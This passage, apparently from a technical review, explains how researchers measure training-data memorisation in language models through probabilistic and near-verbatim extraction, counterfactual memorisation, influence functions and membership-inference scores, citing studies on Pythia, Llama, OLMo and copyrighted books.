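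Limiting the number of attempts gives more useful figures. For 4.4% of the Enron emails, Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of producing the suffix within 500,000 attempts. The same was true of 0.3% of 10,000 emails from a spam-filtering dataset that was not in the training data. This suggests that most of the 4.4% reflects memorisation, although the two collections contain different kinds of email.

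Greedy decoding can overestimate how much memorised text users will see if they sample only a few times. When a suffix counted only if it had at least a 50% chance of appearing, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 sampling attempts per email to match its greedy rate. When the required chance was 99.9%, it needed more than 169. Larger models needed fewer attempts. At a required chance of 90%, Pythia 1B needed 150 attempts to exceed its greedy rate and Pythia 12B needed 40.

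The two measures can rank models differently. Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size trained on the same data. But when Hayes and colleagues compared the models with repeated sampling, GPT-Neo had the higher rate at every number of attempts.

Repetition in the training data widens the gap between the measures. Hayes and colleagues tested phone numbers that occurred several times in the Pile, with the text before each number as the prefix and the number itself as the suffix. Both extraction rates rose with the number of repetitions, but the rate for repeated sampling rose faster.

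### A separate probability for each sampling method

A suffix's log-likelihood gives its probability of being generated only under plain sampling at temperature 1, and other settings can change that probability drastically. Plain sampling gives every suffix a nonzero probability, but for Pythia 2.8B and the Enron emails, top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40 gave about 9,000 of the 10,000 suffixes a probability of zero. Top-*p* sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches *p*, excluded slightly fewer suffixes at *p* = 0.9.

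The setting that extracts the most text also depends on the number of attempts. With a single attempt, and counting suffixes with at least a 10% chance of appearing, *k* = 2 found about 1.5% of the emails, more than greedy decoding or *k* = 40. With more attempts, *k* = 40 found more than *k* = 2. Setting *k* = 2 concentrates probability on the top two tokens, which helps when there are few attempts, but no number of attempts can produce a suffix with a true token ranked third or lower.

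Recalculating the extraction risk for a different temperature or cut-off takes little compute, because one teacher-forced pass is enough for any of these settings. The same pass also covers other divisions between prefix and suffix, because the researcher can choose afterwards which tokens' log-probabilities to add up. A developer who doesn't know what settings users will choose can therefore report the risk for several.

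Researchers increasingly use this kind of measure, commonly called *probabilistic extraction*. For example, *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) scores the probability of the target suffix instead of testing whether the decoded output matches it exactly.

### What average rates hide

Published estimates of the share of training sequences a model has memorised range from 0.1% to 10%. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), a legal paper, cautions that these are averages from particular procedures, models and datasets. An average also gives little information about whether a model has memorised any one text.

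Tiwari and Suh (2024), in *Sequence-Level Leakage Risk of Training Data in Large Language Models*, calculated the probability that Llama and OPT, two model families from Meta, would generate individual sequences. Some suffixes were four-token names, such as those of people and organisations, and others were ordinary 50-token passages. Tiwari and Suh counted a sequence as leaked after $X$ attempts if its probability was above $1/X$, which gives it at least a 63% chance of appearing in those attempts. Sampling leaked more sequences than greedy decoding within about 20 attempts in all but one of their comparisons, and up to 2.14 times as many after 30 attempts.

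On average, larger models leak more training data. Tiwari and Suh tested whether this holds for each sequence, using five OPT models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. About 40% of the names they tested were most probable under a model of intermediate size, and about 10% were less probable under the largest model than under the smallest. For 50-token passages, 27% to 30% were still most probable under an intermediate model, but only around 1% or less were less probable under the largest model than under the smallest.

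Longer prefixes had similarly mixed effects. Extending the prefix from 10 to 50 tokens made about 18% of the names and just over 4% of the longer passages less probable. All these shares are approximate. Tiwari and Suh sorted the sequences into six patterns, and the shares in their tables add up to between 87% and 114% instead of 100%.

A low average for a small model therefore doesn't show that a particular name is safe. However, a high probability for a name is weak evidence of memorisation. For example, the smallest OPT model gave "Heiko Maas" a probability of 46% after a passage about a German diplomatic source and the words "Foreign Minister". Maas was Germany's foreign minister, so a model could predict his name from general knowledge.

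They also found that the last token of a name was on average five to ten times as probable as the first, while in 50-token passages the last token was only about 1.1 times as probable. They suggest that models memorise names more strongly because names are unlike ordinary English. A simpler explanation is that the first tokens of a name leave few options for the rest.

### Individual books

Courts judge copyright infringement work by work, so an average over a whole collection can mislead them. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000. They started a new 100-token sequence every ten characters and calculated the probability that a model would generate the last 50 tokens, the suffix, from the first 50. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one suffix whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold.

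Llama 3.1 70B had an extraction rate of only about 0.6% on random sequences from Books3, counting suffixes that the model had at least a 0.1% chance of generating. But it had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*. More than half of that book was in suffixes that the model had at least a 25% chance of generating, so extracting each one would take about four attempts or fewer on average.

The table compares the first *Harry Potter* book with *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against Meta. The columns give each book's coverage at different minimum probabilities.

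| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.38% | 0.28% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.27% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |

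All three models had trained on both books. Most of the tested models had memorised little of most of the books, and the exceptions were often popular titles. Comparisons between models also depend on the minimum probability chosen. For *Harry Potter*, Llama 1 65B looks about a quarter as exposed as Llama 3.1 70B with a minimum of 1%, but only a tenth as exposed with a minimum of 50%.

Coverage is a lenient measure because it counts a character if even one suffix containing it is above the threshold. A 50-token suffix is around 200 characters long, so each character lies in roughly 20 overlapping suffixes. Coverage also depends on the length of the prefix. At a minimum probability of 0.1%, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

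A reader may be unable to extract a book from a model even when coverage is high. Someone following the measurement procedure would already need half the text to use as prefixes. Generating a suffix at the 0.1% threshold would take about 1,000 attempts on average, and nothing would show which attempt was correct. A paragraph of a novel, unlike a card number, is hard to verify without a copy of the novel.

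Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, Llama 3.1 70B generated a nearly complete copy of the book, which scored 0.992 on a similarity measure where 1 is a perfect match. Cooper and colleagues describe this as an extreme case that does not represent most of the books they tested.

### Near-verbatim copies

Exact scores count a single changed comma as a complete failure. Tiwari and Suh's data included the name "Mariano Rahoy", a misspelling of the Spanish politician Mariano Rajoy. Under top-*k* sampling, the model gave the misspelt name a probability of zero and the correct spelling 97%.

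Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how often a model produces a suffix with small differences. They counted a 50-token continuation as near-verbatim if its edit distance from the true suffix was at most five tokens. With $c$ for the prefix, $y$ for the suffix and $d$ for the edit distance, the near-verbatim generation probability is

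$$p_{\le 5}=\sum_{v:\;d(v,y)\le 5}p(v\mid c)$$

This sum has too many terms to compute in full. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion variants differ from a given suffix by at most two replaced tokens. Estimating a probability of 0.1% reliably by sampling takes about 100,000 continuations per sequence. Cooper and colleagues instead used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial continuations at each step, and added up the probabilities of the results that were close enough to the suffix. The total is a lower bound, because the search can miss variants, but computing it takes only about as much computation as generating 20 samples.

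They applied it to 10,000 Wikipedia sequences from the training data of OLMo 2 32B. The table gives the share of sequences that passed each test.

| Test | Exact copy | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Generation probability of at least 0.1% | 1.42% | 2.57% |

Allowing small differences raises the greedy rate slightly more than switching to probabilities does, and doing both quadruples it. The rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 Wikipedia sequences written after the training cutoff.

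In *The Great Gatsby*, 1,606 sequences passed the near-verbatim test for Llama 2 70B but failed the exact one. About 80% of them had zero probability of being generated exactly, so no number of attempts would have produced the exact text. Their average near-verbatim probability was 8.6%, and the highest was 86%. In one case, the only difference was a space after a dash.

Exact scores also distort comparisons between models of different sizes. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, only 76 *Gatsby* sequences passed the near-verbatim test but not the exact one. The larger model spread more of its probability over slight variants, perhaps because its training data contained several editions of the book. On Wikipedia, larger OLMo 2 models instead put a somewhat greater share of the probability on the exact text.

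Tiwari and Suh's results seem to contradict this, but their near-match score leaves out the exact copy, while Cooper and colleagues add exact and near-verbatim copies together. Tiwari and Suh found that 85% to 95% of four-token names were no easier to extract with one or two wrong tokens than exactly, under top-*k* sampling with *k* = 5. After a wrong first token, a model usually continues with a different name. A name with a 30% chance of appearing exactly and a 20% chance of appearing with one error counts as "no easier" by their score, although the combined risk is 50%. The result also depends on the sampling method, since under plain sampling at least 36% to 52% of names were more likely to appear with one wrong token than exactly.

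A tolerance of five edits suits copyright better than privacy. The greedy version of the handball player's entry was five edits from the original, so it would count as a near-verbatim copy despite giving the wrong Olympics. Five wrong tokens could also include every digit of a phone number. Conversely, a model may output the correct number in a sentence that looks nothing like the training text. Neither exact nor near-verbatim scores measure this kind of disclosure, which *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* distinguishes from reproducing a given suffix.

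### Memorised but out of reach

In their work on matched comparisons, Cooper and colleagues found that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* was above the memorisation threshold of 10⁻²¹ for Llama 3.1 70B, but users could obtain far less of the book.

If a suffix has a probability of 10⁻²¹, it would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95% chance of sampling it at least once. At a thousand attempts per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

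Cooper and colleagues then set a limit of 100,000 attempts per suffix, again with a 95% chance of success. Within that limit, they could extract 12.3% of the book verbatim and at least 18.7% with up to five edits. To be extractable within the limit, a suffix needs a generation probability of about one in 33,000, which is an average of 81% per token, compared with 38% per token at the memorisation threshold.

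They therefore propose that a text should count as extractably memorised only if its score exceeds what the model achieves on comparable unseen text and a stated procedure is almost certain to produce it within a stated number of attempts. Their limit of 100,000 attempts is only an illustration. A service with strict usage limits might justify a lower limit, but a popular product might need a higher one because many users could submit the same prompt. If a million people submitted it, a suffix with a probability of 0.1% would appear about a thousand times.

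Log-likelihood is a misleading measure of risk when probabilities are tiny. A rise from 10⁻⁴⁰ to 10⁻²⁰ adds 46 nats, but the text is still too unlikely for anyone to sample. A rise from 1% to 50% adds 3.9 nats and cuts the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of generating the text from 299 to five. Averages over many texts have the same problem, as the comparison of measures in 95 languages showed. It is better to measure risk by counting the texts that are probable enough to be generated within a given sampling budget.

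The number of samples is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. Cooper and colleagues note that beam search can sometimes find a low-probability suffix with about as much computation as 20 samples, so their second condition allows other decoding methods that need a similar amount. The risk also differs between a model whose provider lets users choose only the temperature and one whose developer releases the weights.

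### Ordinary use

All these probabilities assume that the user types the exact words that precede the passage in the training data. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared such targeted prompts with more ordinary ones. They tested three models with public training data: Comma (7 billion parameters), DFM Decoder (Comma trained further, mostly on Danish) and OLMo 3 32B. They tested DFM Decoder separately against its English and Danish data, which made four combinations of model and training data.

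The targeted prompts were the first 50 tokens of training documents. The other kinds of prompt were everyday sentences, sentences from unseen sources that resembled the training data, a single common word, and an empty prompt. The researchers removed any prompt sentence that occurred in the training data. For each kind of prompt, they sampled 10,000 continuations of up to 256 tokens and searched the full training data for matches. The table shows the share of continuations that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens of training text, as a range over the four combinations.

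| Prompt | Continuations with a long match |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| Sentence resembling the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| Opening of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| None | 1.9% to 41.4% |

Ordinary sentences led to far less copying than targeted prompts, although those closer to the training data led to more copying than everyday ones. Without a prompt, three of the four combinations produced long matches at least as often as with targeted prompts. The highest figure is for OLMo 3. The lowest is for DFM Decoder on its English data, because this model mostly writes Danish without a prompt.

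Much of the unprompted copying was harmless. The researchers examined 100 OLMo 3 outputs chosen for their long matches, and 72 were code or coding exercises. Comma mostly reproduced licences, code and templated pages. But it also copied passages that occurred only once in the training data, producing long matches to them in 6.6% of unprompted continuations, compared with 5.1% for targeted prompts.

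The usual test compares the output with one expected suffix, so it would have missed most of the copying even for targeted prompts. Only 1.0% to 2.2% of the continuations of these prompts reproduced the 50 tokens that followed the prompt in its source document. Most of the long matches came from other documents.

Copying was also concentrated in certain prompts. If every targeted prompt had the same 9.0% to 13.6% chance of producing a long match on each attempt, 61% to 77% of the prompts would produce at least one in ten attempts, but only 21% to 36% did. The formula for repeated attempts therefore applies to each prompt separately, and using an average rate greatly overstates how many prompts will eventually lead to a leak.

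Barmina and colleagues compare ordinary with targeted prompts by dividing the copying rate for ordinary prompts by the sum of the two rates. A score of 0.5 means that both lead to equal amounts of copying. Based on long matches, the score was between 0.04 and 0.22 for sentences and 0.82 for OLMo 3 without a prompt. Because the score is relative, a model that copies constantly can have the same score as one that almost never does, so they recommend reporting the underlying rates as well.

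The study covers only base models, which continue a text, not the chatbots most people use. Further training to follow instructions could make copying more or less common. The study also leaves out prompts that name a document's title, author or topic without quoting from it, which real users might well try.

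## Measuring the influence of a single training sequence

The influence of training on a text depends on how much that training changes the text's probability. This influence can be large even if the text remains far too improbable to extract, since ease of extraction depends on the probability under the finished model. Sequence log-likelihood measures this influence best because multiplying a probability by a given factor always changes its logarithm by the same amount, however small the probability is.

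A researcher needs to choose a score and also to know how the text would have scored if the model had not trained on it, which is harder.

### Four hundred models per dataset

Zhang and colleagues estimated how much training on a document changes a model's token accuracy on it. They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three collections (news articles, web pages and English Wikipedia) and trained 400 models per collection, each on a random quarter of the documents. About 100 models had therefore trained on any given document and about 300 had not. The document's counterfactual memorisation is the average token accuracy of the first group minus that of the second. The same 400 models were used for every document in a collection.

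Chance differences between training runs would hide a document's effect in a simpler comparison of two models, one trained with the document and one without. Suppose a document's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The difference between two models then has a standard error of 4.2 points, compared with 0.35 points for the difference between averages over 100 and 300 models. In practice, separate sets of only 96 models ranked the documents in nearly the same order.

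The models were small, with about 112 million parameters, and were trained for 60 passes over their data, so the effects were large. On news articles, average token accuracy was 47.6% for training documents and 31.1% for unseen ones. The 16.5-point gap is roughly the average counterfactual memorisation, because every document is a training document for some models and unseen by the rest. Tables, text in capital letters and multilingual text had the highest counterfactual memorisation, followed by reports of specific events.

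Token accuracy could show which documents a model predicts correctly only after training on them. It is less informative about very hard documents, which had low scores because even the models trained on them predicted few tokens correctly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models could not learn these documents well, but accuracy would have missed any true tokens that became more probable without becoming the model's top prediction. Accuracy is also less useful for models trained on each text only once, as the Pythia results showed.

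Researchers can use the same models to measure how training on one document affects predictions of another, by scoring the second document instead of the first. Some news articles had a copy in the validation set under a different web address, and training on one such article raised accuracy on its copy by 38 percentage points. For two reports of the same ice hockey game, the effect was 7 points. Zhang and colleagues saw no relationship between the documents when the effect was below 2 points. This method can therefore trace a prediction to its source, but in these small models it mostly found texts with overlapping wording.

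### When near-copies share the credit

Among the roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, counterfactual memorisation fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39). Meeus, Shilov and colleagues tested whether texts with near-duplicates are also harder to extract in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-Neo 1.3B on short questions and answers. One thousand pairs were unique, and another hundred appeared as an original and four copies, each with one random token replaced in the answer. They trained 1,000 models, each on a random half of the data.

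| | Unique pairs | Pairs with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in loss from training on the pair | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of greedy output to the answer (BLEU) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Training on one particular version had only a third of the effect, yet the models reproduced these answers far more closely. Each training set contained half the data, so all four other versions would be missing from only one set in 16, and most models that had not trained on a given version had trained on another. A low influence score is no evidence that a text is safe from extraction, because many small influences can add up.

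The last row of the table shows a remedy. If another training text has nearly as much influence on the target as the target itself, the two are probably near-copies. But checking this requires scoring every training text against every other.

### One sequence, one batch, many models

Lesci and colleagues distinguish three quantities that researchers might all call the memorisation of a text. The hardest to estimate is the effect of a particular sequence on a particular model, which is what an author asking about their own text would want to know. Retraining the model without the sequence would not isolate this effect, because a tiny change in the weights can grow during the rest of training. The difference between the two models would then combine the lasting effect of the sequence with accidental divergence.

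Lesci and colleagues instead use difference-in-differences to estimate the average effect on a batch of sequences in one model. The precision of the estimate depends on how many sequences they sample and how much these vary. The average also does not show how the effect is distributed. An average gain of 30 nats could mean that every sequence gained 30, or that one in ten gained 300 and the others nothing.

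Zhang and colleagues measured the third quantity, the average effect of one sequence over many retrained models. Lesci and colleagues call it architectural, because it describes what a type of model tends to memorise under a given training procedure. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of models. The average doesn't show the circumstances of any single run, including when the sequence appeared in training. If a sequence gains 20 nats when it appears late and nothing when it appears early, the average over random orders might be 10, which describes neither case.

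### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a text without retraining. Write $\theta$ for the trained weights, $N$ for the number of training texts and $L(\theta,x)$ for the loss on text $x$. The weights after removing $x$ are approximately

$$\theta_{-x}\approx\theta+\frac1N\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(\theta,x)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ gives the direction in which the loss on $x$ rises fastest, and the weights move in this direction when $x$ is removed from the training data. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction, and its inverse determines how far the weights move. The researcher then scores $x$ with the old and new weights and takes the difference.

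The method works well on simple problems. The mean of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 is 4, which is also the number with the smallest average squared distance from the five values. If the loss is half the squared distance, the curvature is 1 and the gradient for the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. The formula gives 4 − 6/5 = 2.8 as the mean after removing 10, while the true mean is 2.5.

Lesci and colleagues explain that the approximation assumes that the loss is strictly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), that its curvature is positive in every direction, and that training has reached that minimum. Language models typically satisfy none of these conditions, which can strongly bias the estimates. The formula also does not apply to a model partway through training, whose weights are still far from any minimum. Alternatives such as TracIn, which Meeus and colleagues describe, avoid the matrix by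 summing the similarity between two texts' gradients at several checkpoints.

### Membership inference

Membership inference uses a text's score to infer whether the model trained on it. If training on a text raises its log-likelihood, an unusually high log-likelihood suggests that the text was in the training data. The simplest test flags every text whose log-likelihood exceeds a fixed threshold, but it also flags texts that any model would predict well.

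Stronger tests use reference models. The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, trains some models with the text and others without it, fits a normal distribution to the losses in each group, and asks which distribution better explains the target model's loss:

$$\Lambda(x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}\big(L(\theta,x)\big)}{p_{\text{out}}\big(L(\theta,x)\big)}$$

Suppose the losses average 2.40 in models trained with the text and 2.45 in models trained without it, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the target model's loss is 2.38, the likelihood ratio is about 2.5. This raises the probability of membership from a prior of 50% to 71%.

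LiRA, a membership inference attack, needs the same two groups of models as counterfactual memorisation. Counterfactual memorisation is the size of the effect of training on a sequence, while the success of membership inference depends on that size relative to the variation between runs.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested how well membership inference works when compute is not a constraint. They trained over 4,000 models similar to GPT-2, each on a random half of a pool of up to 100 million web texts, and generally used 128 reference models per attack. They report the AUC, which is the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The table shows the results for models that passed over their data once, with about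 20 training tokens per parameter.

| Parameters (millions) | 10 | 85 | 140 | 302 | 489 | 604 | 1,018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.592 | 0.699 | 0.683 | 0.689 | 0.547 | 0.654 | 0.553 |

In the comparison across model sizes, the attack always beats guessing, but its AUC never reaches 0.7. More reference models would hardly help, since doubling them from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. The irregular trend across sizes has no firm explanation. When the researchers kept the amount of data fixed instead, larger models were consistently more vulnerable. Repeating the data also helped the attacker. In one experiment with the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after one pass over the data to 0.797 after ten. The loss was also a better score for the attack than the average logit, with an AUC of 0.678 compared with 0.576.

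If the ratio of effect to noise were the same for every text, an AUC of 0.68 would mean that training on a text shifts its loss by about two thirds of the standard deviation between runs. Judgements about whether a single text was in the training data are therefore unstable. Hayes and colleagues estimated each training text's chance of being identified correctly and found that many were near 50%, with an average standard deviation of 14 percentage points across runs. Longer texts and texts that came late in training were easier to identify.

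### Scores without reference models

Few people can train 128 language models, so many attacks use only the target model's own probabilities. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of the least probable K% of tokens, on the theory that an unseen text usually contains a few very improbable tokens. With K at 50%, the landlord sentence scores −3.11 under the model trained on it, which is the average for "Our" and "landlord". Under the model not trained on it, "teapots" has a log-probability of −6.91 and the sentence scores −5.41. Training on the sentence therefore raises its Min-K% score by 2.3 nats per token, compared with 1.4 for the average over all four tokens.

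A variant called Min-K%++ first standardises each log-probability by subtracting the average log-probability of tokens drawn from the model's own prediction and dividing by their standard deviation. *TRAP*, a September 2026 paper on privacy in fine-tuning, identifies a flaw in this step. The standardised score approaches zero when the model is nearly certain of the true token, so a token's score can fall as the model memorises it better. For example, if only one other token is possible, a true token with a probability of 0.90 scores 0.33, but one with a probability of 0.99 scores 0.10.

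Tao and Shokri (2025), in *(Token-Level) InfoRMIA*, compared several such scores on Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Averaged over seven parts of the Pile, every method had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.55, but AUCs were higher on code from GitHub, at 0.61 to 0.72. They also found that Min-K% is better at recognising unseen texts than at confidently identifying training texts, because a very improbable token is evidence against membership, but the absence of such tokens is only weak evidence of membership.

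### What averaging over a sequence hides

Training raised the log-probability of "teapots" by 5.5 nats. The same gain averaged over a Pythia training sequence of 2,049 tokens would be 0.003 nats per token, which is too small to distinguish from noise.

Tao and Shokri therefore score each token separately. With $\bar p$ for the average prediction of the reference models, their token-level score is

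$$s_t=\ln\frac{p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{\bar p(x_t\mid x_{<t})}+\sum_v\bar p(v\mid x_{<t})\ln\frac{\bar p(v\mid x_{<t})}{p_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})}$$

The first term is the gain in the true token's log-probability. The second measures how far the whole prediction has moved from that of the reference models, regardless of which token is correct, which makes the score harder to interpret. Suppose the reference models give the true token a probability of 0.10 and two other tokens 0.60 and 0.30, while the target model gives them 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. The score is 1.2, although the true token's probability is the same in both cases.

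In a model fine-tuned on synthetic documents with labelled personal details, private tokens scored slightly lower on average than the rest. The two highest average sequence scores came mainly from non-private text. A successful attack on whole sequences may therefore reveal little about whether the model memorised the private parts. In a model fine-tuned on news, by contrast, people's names scored higher on average than ordinary words (0.156 against 0.095).

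*TRAP* measures the effect of averaging. It splits a collection into random halves, trains one model on each, and subtracts the second model's log-probabilities from the first's on texts from the first half. Averaged over random splits, this difference equals counterfactual memorisation measured by log-likelihood. The method needs two models instead of hundreds, but a single pair gives a noisy estimate.

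In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Pythia-160M on invented job applications containing secret codes. They trained each of 35 configurations twice, stopping once at the lowest validation loss and once much later. Scores computed on the secrets alone rose with the extra training in 91% to 94% of the configurations, but scores averaged over all tokens rose in only 66% to 69%. On the secrets, the average advantage over the other model grew from 0.84 to 4.03 nats.

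An average over a dataset can also hide strong memorisation of a few examples. In another *TRAP* experiment, 20 of 2,000 training examples asked for a random number that appeared nowhere in the prompt. The model memorised those numbers almost perfectly while its overall validation loss still looked normal. Stopping training when validation loss is lowest gives little protection in such cases, because the other 1,980 examples largely determine when that minimum occurs.

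### Detectable but not extractable

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether the texts most vulnerable to membership inference are easy to extract. They took the 1,000 texts that LiRA scored highest for a 140-million-parameter model, 713 of which were training texts. For each, they calculated the probability that the model would generate the second 50 tokens when given the first 50. The most extractable training text had a probability of about one in 100,000, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. They report no correlation between the two kinds of vulnerability.

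This result covers only one small model after a single pass over its data, and only the texts at the top of one ranking. If none of the texts is realistically extractable, the experiment cannot show how the risk of membership inference relates to the risk of extraction in models that do reproduce their training data. The two risks probably still diverge, because membership inference depends on how much training changed a text's probability, while extraction depends on the probability itself.

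*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tested how well membership scores pick the genuine continuation from 20 candidates that GPT-Neo 1.3B generated for each of 1,000 training prefixes. Most scores did about as well as plain likelihood, a few did marginally better, and Min-K%++ did worse. With the best generation method, selecting by likelihood alone gave the exact suffix for 50.7% of the prefixes. The more elaborate scores correct for differences in predictability between texts, which are probably smaller here because all the candidates continue the same prefix.

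### Whether small effects matter

If even the clearest cases of membership are practically impossible to extract, tiny shifts in likelihood matter little to someone who only wants to know whether a model will output their text. A high LiRA score alone is also weak evidence that a developer used a particular document, because more than a quarter of the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked highest were not in the training data.

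Studies of training often have only small effects to measure. Lesci and colleagues relied on such effects for their findings about the learning rate and forgetting, and they also suggest using the immediate effect of training on a batch to plan experiments. Any normally trained model should improve at least slightly on a batch it has just seen, so a study that cannot detect this improvement needs more sequences.

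Auditors care about a single sequence's influence because membership in the training data can itself be sensitive, for instance when every record in a dataset belongs to a patient with the same disease. A membership inference attack that is weak on average can still seriously expose some people. *TRAP* cites an audit of medical imaging models in which such an attack barely beat guessing overall but identified some patients almost perfectly.

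A smooth score such as log-probability is also useful for preventing memorisation. Token accuracy changes too abruptly to be used directly for this. *TRAP* penalises a model during training whenever its log-probability for a token exceeds the reference model's by more than a set margin. In the experiment with 20 random numbers, the penalty brought memorisation close to the level of an untrained model and raised held-out loss by only a few thousandths of a nat. However, the resulting model had trained on only half the data, and the researchers did not test it against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

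Pooling weak evidence is most useful for attribution. If training shifts each text's loss by two thirds of a standard deviation and the errors are independent, the average shift over 100 texts is almost seven standard errors from zero. A publisher could then show that a developer had trained on its archive, even if the evidence for any one article was inconclusive. Kuditipudi and colleagues used the same principle to link models to their training order through very weak correlations.
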